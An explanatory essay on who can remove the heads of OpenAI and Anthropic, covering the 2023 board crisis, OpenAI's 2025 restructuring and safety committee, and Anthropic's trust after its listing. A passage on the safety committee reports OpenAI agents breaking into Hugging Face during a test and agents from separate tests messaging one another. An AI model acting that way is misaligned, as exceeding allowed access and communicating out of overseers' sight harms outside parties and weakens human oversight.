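After Altman's admission, Fridman suggested a more positive interpretation, that "the people still have power, so the board can't be too powerful, either". Altman agreed that a balance of power was good. Earlier in the interview, he had complained that the directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves", and said he would like OpenAI's board to answer to the world as a whole, as far as practical. Fridman also acknowledged that someone could manipulate a crowd into overriding a board.

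Four people had put a great deal at risk without consulting anyone. *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance* (Trautman and Foster, 2025) describes a decision that could have made OpenAI lose hundreds of highly skilled employees and their knowledge. It is reasonable to want someone to be able to stop such a decision.

Fried and Reiter (2026), two researchers at Harvard Law School, give this view its fullest scholarly support in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. Critics of boards like OpenAI's usually fear that directors will do too little because they will give in to investors, partners and staff. Fried and Reiter think such directors may also do too much. They call these directors "agents without principals" because nobody can replace them and nothing rewards them for serving the mission.

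Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the company's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. The directors had hurt the investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

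Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the firing endangered the investors' whole stake, Altman stayed, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left. But their account puts all the blame on the directors. Altman stayed because employees and Microsoft fought the firing, so if the firing was right, employees and Microsoft were largely responsible for the damage to the mission. Fried and Reiter also count Murati among the safety-minded people who left, although she had worked for Altman's return and testified that her complaint about him was not about safety. They say they don't know whether society would be better off without directors of this kind at OpenAI.

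### Can people with a financial stake replace a board with a public duty?

Altman gave perhaps the best evidence that the staff were not simply protecting their money. At Davos he said that carrying out their threat would have "torched everyone's equity", which for many was most of their wealth. But Microsoft was offering to match their pay and was prepared to spend enough to cover their shares. Even employees who knew none of this could expect the threat to work, in which case the share sale would probably go ahead, so they had much less reason to fear losing money by making the threat than Altman's remark suggests.

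The letter also asked for new independent directors, so the staff accepted that Altman should answer to someone. But the two people it named were Bret Taylor, whom Altman had already wanted on the board, and Will Hurd, the former director whose presidential campaign Altman had offered to fund. Nadella promised in a podcast interview that Microsoft would never again be "surprised like this". That aim is sensible for a business partner, but it has nothing to do with whether AGI benefits humanity. By the end of the month, Microsoft had the right to send an observer to board meetings.

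The people who overruled the directors were an odd check on a board criticized for answering to no one, because they answered to the public even less. An attorney general could take the directors to court for neglecting the charity's purpose, though the process would be slow. The employees had no such public duty and could not be sued for signing a letter, and Nadella's duties were to Microsoft and its shareholders.

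Still, such a group might do more good than harm if boards usually fire people for bad reasons. Suppose staff block ten dismissals. Nine were mistakes that would each have done society 10 units of harm, and the tenth would have removed a dangerous chief executive who does 200 units of harm by staying. The staff are right nine times out of ten, but they prevent 90 units of harm and allow 200. If the dangerous executive does only 50, blocking all ten does more good than harm. That lower figure may be realistic at an ordinary company, but it is hard to justify at one whose leaders warn that their product could cause irreversible harm.

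Employees and partners can therefore help stop a reckless board, but they are poor replacements for directors, because their interest in the company's success is strongest when a public-minded board most needs to limit that success.

### The case that the check partly held

Altman made concessions to return. He gave up his board seat, accepted an investigation and let D'Angelo stay. He told Fridman that the old directors had suggested Summers, while he had suggested Taylor before that weekend. So two of the three interim directors, Summers and D'Angelo, were not his original picks, and together they could outvote Taylor. If a dismissal can succeed by producing an equivalent settlement, these concessions are some evidence that this one did.

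But the concessions did not last long. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when the investigation ended, less than four months after agreeing to give it up. The new chair was his earlier candidate, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were gone. The directors had wanted a chief executive who would tell them what they needed to know, and none of the concessions guaranteed that. The vote gave them some bargaining power, but the settlement achieved much less than removing him would have.

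### If the staff protected a dangerous chief executive

Suppose an AI company's directors discover that the chief executive has ordered the release of a new model and hidden test results showing that it could help amateurs make a biological weapon. They fire him. Most of the staff, who are weeks away from selling their shares, say they will leave with him, and a partner company with a licence to the technology offers them all jobs.

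Many employees would probably abandon such a person once they knew the facts, so the staff's judgement would make a revolt less likely, but it would not rule one out. The directors might be unable to publish the details without helping people make the weapon, and the chief executive would have his own version of events. Some employees who believed the directors might still sign, as Rosie Campbell did, because they expected everyone else to leave and preferred to keep the company together.

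Weiss gives an example of when directors would give in to a threat. An investor threatens to shut down a startup unless it immediately releases a product without a safety feature that would add 10 to the product's value to society. The directors care only about society, and a shutdown is worth zero. If the product is worth 5 without the feature, they release it, even though society loses the extra 10. If it is worth −15, they refuse and let the company close. The threat works on these directors only if giving in does less harm than closing, so directors who give in are not necessarily weak or corrupt.

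If keeping the chief executive is bad enough, public-minded directors should refuse, however many people threaten to leave. This principle is reassuring at first, and it suggests that OpenAI's directors may have given in partly because they did not think Altman was that dangerous. Toner came closest to the harder position of refusing anyway when she said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Altman later praised the remark as "what courage of convictions actually looks like".

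But Weiss's example assumes that closing the company ends the project, which Microsoft's offer had made unlikely at OpenAI. In the imagined case, the directors could refuse and the dangerous executive could still continue the project elsewhere with the same researchers. A large public company with much to lose might well fire him if it were his new employer, but the original directors would have no say in that decision.

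The imagined case most weakens the idea that staff and partners are an adequate check, since they would be using the same powers to protect the source of the danger. A settlement like Altman's would not help much either, because a chief executive without a board seat can still order a release. Better preparation would help more than in 2023, because the directors would have one grave fact to present instead of many small ones. But even a skilled board's power could fail for the same reason it did in 2023, because the board controls a company and the people it worries about can leave.

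### How far one case can take the argument

One failure is enough to disprove a guarantee, so since November 2023 it is no longer reasonable to believe that a board with no shareholders above it can always remove a chief executive who has no votes.

It is much harder to say how often such a board would fail. Someone who initially treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely expects half of these dismissals to succeed. After one failure, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession lowers that estimate to a third, which is a noticeable drop but still far from zero. The case also can't show which causes mattered, because OpenAI had a popular chief executive, staff with valuable shares, a partner ready to hire them and directors who would not explain themselves, all in the same week.

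Weiss declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic because two companies are too few. Fried and Reiter, however, argue that investors would be unwise to ignore the public meltdowns at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, the two companies with directors of this kind who were fully protected from investors. They acknowledge that the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked for about two decades before it failed. The two failures also differed. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's operations and could make its own deal with the licensee, while OpenAI's directors had full legal control but lost to their own employees and a supplier.

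Scholars and commentators disagree about the remedy for similar reasons. After California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, an article in Lawfare argued that companies should do more to insulate their internal overseers from the profit motive and the ordinary hierarchy. Fried and Reiter see insulation itself as the risk. Yet no investor could remove an OpenAI director in 2023, so more protection from investors would have changed very little. To make a difference, the protection would have to cover how the company pays its staff and where it gets its computing power.

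*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers two ways to do this. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over, say, three years. It could also sell bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept to its social mission, and use the money to pay people in cash instead of equity. But whoever measured safety would control everyone's pay, some harms might not appear for decades, and few investors would want to buy the bonds.

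Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring every AI startup to have a board committee on safety. The law would at least apply to all competitors at once, but the committee would be as exposed to a staff revolt as the rest of the board. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, accepts in his article on the crisis, *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), that good corporate governance can help for a while. But he concludes that it cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", as Board Agenda (2023) reports.

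To judge who controls a company, Weiss recommends looking beyond its legal documents and asking who is most indispensable to its survival. By that measure, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had very little control of OpenAI in November 2023, and the board lost most of its control when Sutskever changed sides.

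## Who can remove Altman now?

The interim board that took Altman back in November 2023 had the same legal power to dismiss him as the directors before it.

### The WilmerHale investigation

OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that Taylor and Summers had chosen WilmerHale to investigate the firing after interviewing several law firms. The firm's lawyers could examine the complaints that had reached the old board and any other problems they found. Over three months, they read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives.

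OpenAI released a summary of WilmerHale's findings on 8 March 2024. The law firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It thought the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but had rushed the decision without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

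That conclusion gave Altman only limited support, because the old board could dismiss a chief executive without cause, even if his conduct did not require it. WilmerHale also found that the November announcement had accurately given the directors' reasons, including their belief that Altman was "not consistently candid". OpenAI did not disclose whether the lawyers thought that belief was correct.

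Outsiders cannot check the report's finding that safety played no part in Altman's removal, because OpenAI never published the report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. The 2026 testimony is now better evidence on some points. McCauley confirmed under oath that three complaints about the internal safety board had contributed to her decision, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The two accounts are compatible if the directors objected to Altman misinforming them about safety reviews but did not think the models themselves were dangerous.

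The board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman took back his seat. Three new directors joined at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who used to run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. They had much more experience of large organisations than the directors of 2023, but none of them came from AI research. OpenAI also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and tightened its rules on conflicts of interest.

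### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would control its own operations. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and focused on charitable work in health care, education and science.

Under that plan, Altman might have been easier to remove in one respect, since investors could have replaced a board that protected him. But they would have had little reason to do so if what endangered the public was also making them money.

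Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing OpenAI's intentions that October, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also involved. In February 2025, OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights, partly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk, according to *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025). In May, OpenAI abandoned the plan to end nonprofit control.

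OpenAI and Delaware describe that retreat a little differently. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its directors had decided after "serious deliberation", consultation with civic leaders and "engagement" with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both sides had reason to claim credit, but the prompting probably influenced the decision considerably, because either attorney general could have taken OpenAI to court over the conversion.

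Both officials agreed in October 2025 not to object, in return for commitments. On 28 October the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that the Foundation controls.

### Who appoints and dismisses the directors

The Foundation owns a special class of OpenAI Group shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the Foundation keeps these shares, its board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. The memorandum does not require a reason or a special majority for removal, so an ordinary majority of the Foundation's directors is presumably enough. OpenAI says the Foundation can replace directors "at any time".

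Shareholders have a weaker version of the same power. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports, based on OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, that a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove directors. But the other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, and they cannot choose the replacements.

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held 47 percent. If every share carries one vote, the shareholders outside the Foundation had 74 percent of the votes and needed about 67 percent, so roughly nine-tenths of their votes would have had to go the same way. Each time OpenAI sells new shares, the Foundation's percentage falls unless it buys enough of them too, and a smaller fraction of the other shareholders'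 votes is then enough.

| Who acts | What they can do | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's board | Dismiss Altman as chief executive | Presumably a majority of its directors |
| The Foundation's board | Remove any OpenAI Group director, including Altman, and appoint a replacement | Presumably a majority of its directors |
| OpenAI Group's shareholders | Remove directors but not replace them | Two-thirds of the vote, and at most a third of the board in twelve months |
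| The Foundation's safety committee | Stop the release of a model, but not dismiss anyone | A decision under rules that OpenAI has not published |
| An attorney general | Ask a court to enforce the Foundation's duties and commitments | A lawsuit |

On paper, the Foundation's power is close to what the nonprofit board had in 2023. The main difference is that the mission used to come before profit in every decision, while OpenAI Group's directors now have to ignore shareholders' financial interests only on "safety and security issues" and can weigh profit against the mission on everything else. The nonprofit has also lost its right to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain still judged the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal.

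The two boards have mostly the same members. By late 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. All except Kolter and Christiano also sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI argues this overlap avoids "fragmented governance". It does mean the people supervising the company know what its own board knows.

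It also means that nine people are supposed to supervise themselves. Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to do that by firing Altman, but its failure supports Weissman's claim more than it contradicts it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferential to Altman.

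Many of them also have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez and Vince, who joined in July 2026, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. According to the critics' scorecard *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. The memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but lets the board itself decide who qualifies.

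Christiano is the clearest exception. The 2023 directors had considered him for a seat during their deadlock with Altman. He joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano warned that AI could soon escape human control, with catastrophic results, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. A board that wanted only deference would be unlikely to have picked him. But he has one vote of eleven, and he can only observe on OpenAI Group's board.

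### What the safety committee can stop

The attorneys general insisted that the Safety and Security Committee belong to the Foundation rather than the company it oversees. Kolter chairs it, and Christiano is now a member. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter may attend all OpenAI Group board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

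The committee has used this authority. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that OpenAI had not explained when or why the committee acted. Cooperation over a short delay is weak evidence of what would happen if the committee blocked an important product for a year.

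The limits of its powers are also unclear. The attorneys general secured an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines it. The formal wording is strongest on releases, but a chief executive could do a great deal with a powerful model that OpenAI used only internally.

It is also unclear how much the committee finds out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. As early as May, staff had noticed agents from supposedly separate tests messaging one another. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these warnings, and found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack.

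Two months later OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Reuters reported on 28 September. The committee had the power to order such a delay, and Christiano had joined it 19 days earlier. But Jain's explanation was about internal testing, and it is unclear whether the committee or either board was involved in the decision. If OpenAI's managers made it on their own, that is to their credit, but it reveals little about what the directors could force them to do.

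### Musk's attempt to have a court remove Altman

Musk tried to bypass the directors by suing in federal court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

The outcome did not settle whether a court would ever remove the head of an AI company at a former donor's request. It does show that this route is slow, since Musk's case took about two years from complaint to verdict.

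### A removal in December 2026, step by step

Suppose that in December 2026 several directors come to believe that Altman is again keeping important things from them. They want to remove him as chief executive and expect him to resist.

Today's directors would be somewhat better placed to collect evidence than the directors of 2023, who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Employees have a hotline, and Kolter has a right to information. But the directors still work part-time and depend on management for most of what they know. The company has also grown from 770 employees in 2023 to about 4,000.

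A majority against Altman would be easier to assemble now than in 2023, when his opponents could not lose a single vote. He is now the only executive on either board. If all nine of OpenAI Group's directors vote, five can dismiss him, so his opponents could lose three of the eight outside directors and still have a majority.

The Foundation could also make up for one missing vote. If only four of those eight outsiders wanted Altman gone, they would lose on OpenAI Group's board. But with the two Foundation-only directors, Kolter and Christiano, they would have six of the Foundation's eleven votes. They could then give Altman's seat on OpenAI Group's board to someone who agreed with them, which would give them five of the nine votes there. If three or fewer outsiders wanted him gone, the support of Kolter and Christiano would not be enough.

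It is much harder to judge whether five directors would vote that way. D'Angelo is the only current director who has ever voted to dismiss Altman, and all the others joined after Altman had won his job back. They know that Toner and McCauley lost their board seats after voting to remove him. With more directors involved, a plan to dismiss Altman would also be harder to keep secret, since one doubtful director could warn him before the vote.

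The directors would next have to decide whose interests count. If Altman had misled them about a dangerous model, OpenAI Group's board could probably treat his dismissal as a safety issue and disregard the shareholders, but it probably could not do so if he had hidden a personal investment. WilmerHale attributed the 2023 firing to a loss of trust, not to safety concerns, so directors making the same decision today might have to consider investors' losses. The same people would still owe their duty to the mission as Foundation directors, so they could have different obligations on each board, which is a new weakness.

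WilmerHale's criticisms suggest that a board seeking to remove Altman should investigate fully, hear his side and warn the people whose help the company needs. Following that advice would make the decision easier to defend, but it would also give Altman weeks to organise, and nothing in the new structure removes that difficulty. Members of the Foundation's board must now be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and an attorney general who already understood their concerns might publicly support their right to act.

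They would also need a successor the staff would accept. Brockman, who is still president, resigned within hours of Altman's firing in 2023 and might do so again. He has no vote on either board, but his departure could lead others to leave. He also could not count on the staff's loyalty, since employees forced him to back down over AI policy in October 2026.

The employees' financial motive remains strong. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee, the highest of any technology startup in history (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Altman still has no direct equity, so he could not vote against his dismissal as a shareholder (Business Today, 2026, *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO*).

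One company would now find it much harder to hire all of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft was ready to spend up to $29 billion in 2023, when OpenAI was worth about $86 billion. By June 2026 OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, and compensating staff for their shares would cost a rival about $43 billion for every 5 percent of the company they owned. Few companies could afford that, and 4,000 people are less likely to move as a group. Small teams could still leave for good jobs elsewhere, and the directors might fear losing a few hundred key researchers almost as much as losing everyone.

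The October 2025 deal both weakened and strengthened Microsoft's position. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, so a new chief executive could turn to other suppliers more easily. But OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft kept its rights to the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models until 2030 or the verified arrival of AGI, whichever comes first, so an OpenAI team that moved to Microsoft could still continue much of its work.

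Microsoft's 27 percent stake was worth about $135 billion when the deal closed, so Microsoft would lose far more if OpenAI fell apart now than it could have lost in 2023. It therefore has less reason to encourage a walkout and more reason to press the directors to take Altman back before one starts.

If five of OpenAI Group's nine directors voted against Altman, investors could now punish them directly. With enough support, shareholders could remove three of those five within a year. The Foundation would appoint the replacements, so this would not by itself bring Altman back, but the risk of removal might frighten directors who value their seats.

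The Foundation has also acquired a fortune that depends on OpenAI's share price. The charity had about $19 million in assets in 2022. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and another $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If firing Altman cut the value of that equity by a fifth, the Foundation would lose about $28 billion that it could have spent on medical research or AI safety. The directors in 2023 could regard such losses as mainly the investors' problem, but now even a director who cared only about the mission would have to take them seriously, because the charity would be losing its own money.

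Firing Altman now would also come at a bad time. The 2023 firing threatened a sale of employees' shares, and a firing in December 2026 would interrupt a larger fundraising effort that is already in difficulty. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both figures after investors showed less interest than it expected. OpenAI spends more than it earns, so it could not easily delay raising the money.

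Altman's opponents would therefore find it easier to win the vote than in 2023, but they could well find it harder to withstand the pressure in the week afterwards. A mass move of staff to Microsoft, the threat that Toner said had changed the board's thinking, has become less likely. But the directors would face larger and more widely spread financial losses, some of them the Foundation's own. A well-prepared board that could point to a grave, specific failure might withstand that pressure, but one with the evidence of 2023, a long list of smaller complaints about candour, would probably struggle.

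A stock market listing could change this again. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. Altman ruled out listing that year, telling Fortune's editor that "given everything happening with safety" it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

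Once the shares trade publicly, staff would no longer depend on a single arranged sale to cash out, which would remove one cause of the 2023 panic. But the share price would react to any dismissal within minutes, and every shareholder would see it. New public shareholders might also press for a more conventional board that they could elect.

The Foundation will keep control after a listing only if it keeps its Class N shares and their rights. Under California's memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the shares. Nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the board of the company that would go public. The Foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any material reduction in the shares' rights. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that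 the Foundation will still be able to appoint and remove directors after the listing.

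## Would Anthropic's trust hold where OpenAI's board did not?

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect most of the directors, and people who buy the shares get almost no say in who runs the company.

Only Anthropic's directors can dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. To remove him, the trustees would have to put enough willing directors on the board, and those directors would then have to vote him out. OpenAI's nonprofit directors needed only the vote. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who compared OpenAI's board with Ben & Jerry's, said in June 2026 that Anthropic's arrangement was still untested. Nothing made public since suggests that the trustees have tried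 to remove Amodei.

### How the trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and set up the present one in 2023. It is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. That aim, which is also the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. One of them was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

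The trust had four trustees and one vacancy at the time of the listing. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October.

Their power comes from a single share. Anthropic has five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes:

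| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors, now four of seven |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | The remaining 49.9 percent |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
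| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

(Anthropic's Class N is unrelated to the OpenAI shares of the same name, which carry the power to appoint directors.)

The trustees gained their powers gradually. The lawyers who designed the trust planned for it to elect one of five directors at first and three later, as they explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board has grown to seven directors, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

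The trust has rarely had four directors in place. Anthropic announced on 14 April that the trust's appointees had become a majority, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned on 22 May, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and a third person whose identity outsiders had to work out. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) inferred that it was Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. Kingston, a business ethics professor, thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. If so, trustees who wanted to remove her brother could hardly have relied on her vote.

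One of the trust's four seats is also "designated." If the trustees choose a new person for it, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, describes this rule.

That condition could decide whether Amodei keeps his job. Suppose all seven seats are full and the trustees want him out. If the four directors they chose agree, they can remove him by four votes to three, and the employees have no say. But if the designated director sides with Amodei, only three directors would vote to remove him. The trustees would have to replace the designated director first, and the employees might be able to stop them. Excluding Amodei from the vote because of his conflict of interest would make little difference, since the vote would then tie at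 three to three.

Altman lost both his job as CEO and his board seat in 2023. Amodei would remain a director even if he were dismissed as CEO, because the trustees do not control his seat. He could still attend board meetings and vote on his successor's plans.

### What the listing changed

Before the listing, common shareholders elected the two Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The founders' Class F share now has enough votes to decide those three seats, so outside investors no longer have a director of their own.

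The founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei had about 2 percent in August. Each founder has promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the Class F share keeps its votes no matter how much equity they give away or how much the company dilutes their stakes.

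But the share does not give Amodei personal control. A majority of the seven founders has to agree on how to vote it. If they cannot, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share never expires. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Amodei has some extra votes of his own, because two charities that own Anthropic shares have irrevocably given him the right to vote them.

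### What Anthropic wanted the trust to do

Anthropic published its explanation of the trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board fired Altman, so the design was not a response to that crisis. The explanation's premise is that the public, unlike shareholders, cannot elect or sue directors, even though AI could harm the public badly. The trust is meant to be "a different kind of stockholder" that can hold a majority of the directors to account on the public's behalf.

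Anthropic did not expect the trustees to interfere in everyday business. It had extreme events in mind, and gave the example of making sure that executives have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks when they could gain by being first to market. It also called the trust an experiment and said it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example".

OpenAI's directors in 2023 supervised the chief executive and chose one another. Anthropic divided those jobs between trustees and directors. The trustees choose directors but do not run the company, and they can replace directors who run it badly. They could also replace a director who wavered, as Sutskever did in 2023, except perhaps the designated director. But this would take time, and each replacement would alert Amodei that he might be removed.

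Fried thinks Anthropic's model is better, mainly because it limits the people in charge of the mission. When he and Idan Reiter studied it before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. He called this a "kill switch" and expected it to make trustees back down before they did anything investors strongly opposed. The trust also elects only a majority of the board, and some board decisions need more than a simple majority. Fried counts all these limits in the trust's favour, but they would be weaknesses to anyone who wants the trustees to be able to resist investors.

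### The case that the trust is too weak

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, took the second view. Anthropic had said that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large they must be. If Amazon and Google owned enough of the company, profit-minded investors might easily reach the threshold. They might never need to use this power, since trustees who knew that investors could abolish the trust might avoid upsetting them. Stein-Perlman also argued that publishing the agreement would do Anthropic very little harm unless the terms were embarrassing.

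He claimed only that Anthropic had given the public no way to tell whether the trust was powerless. He did not claim that it was, or that it should have as much power as possible.

Anthropic had already defended the override itself. It wrote in 2023 that such an arrangement should be hard to undo, but that people rarely get one right the first time, so the majorities needed to change it would rise as the trust gained power. That is a fair reason to have an override, but not to hide the numbers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October 2026 that the trust's terms were still undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic publicly filed the trust and founder agreements along with its prospectus.

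The listing also dealt with the worry about Amazon and Google. They owned 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company after the offering, but their shares carried no general voting rights.

Company insiders are now the people best placed to overrule the trustees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can do it. The division of board seats at least partly supports his conclusion. The founders choose three directors, and if the employees protect a designated director who agrees with those three, the founders' side has four votes of seven. This weakness is more serious than the one Stein-Perlman feared, that investors might abolish the trust to protect their money, because the founders include the person the trustees may one day need to remove.

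Critics also doubt that the trustees are the right people. Stein-Perlman worried that the trust's two AI safety experts might have left without similar replacements. By the summer of 2026 Kingston thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI less well. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Stubbs, who joined later and advises the US government on national security science, only partly fills the gap. Anthropic said Bernanke's knowledge of the economy was useful for studying AI's effects, and Shah praised his independence and his judgement in a crisis. Experience of a financial crisis may well be worth more than technical knowledge when dismissing a chief executive under pressure, but the trustees would first have to recognise that something was wrong.

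The trustees' independence is also open to question. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped select the first trustees, who began the line of succession. In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its chief executive.

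### The pressures of 2023, applied to Anthropic

If the directors chosen by the trustees dismissed Amodei, he might fight back, as Altman did. Much of the staff would probably be loyal to him, and many own valuable shares. A staff threat to leave together would be easy to believe, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group.

Hiring all of Anthropic's staff would be expensive for a rival. At the closing price on 20 November, a company that wanted to compensate them for their shares would have to pay about $75 billion for every 5 percent of Anthropic they owned. Employees who join a competitor also lose their Class E shares. The shares have no monetary value, so losing them would not deter anyone from leaving, but employees who carried out a threat to join a rival would give up their say over the designated director.

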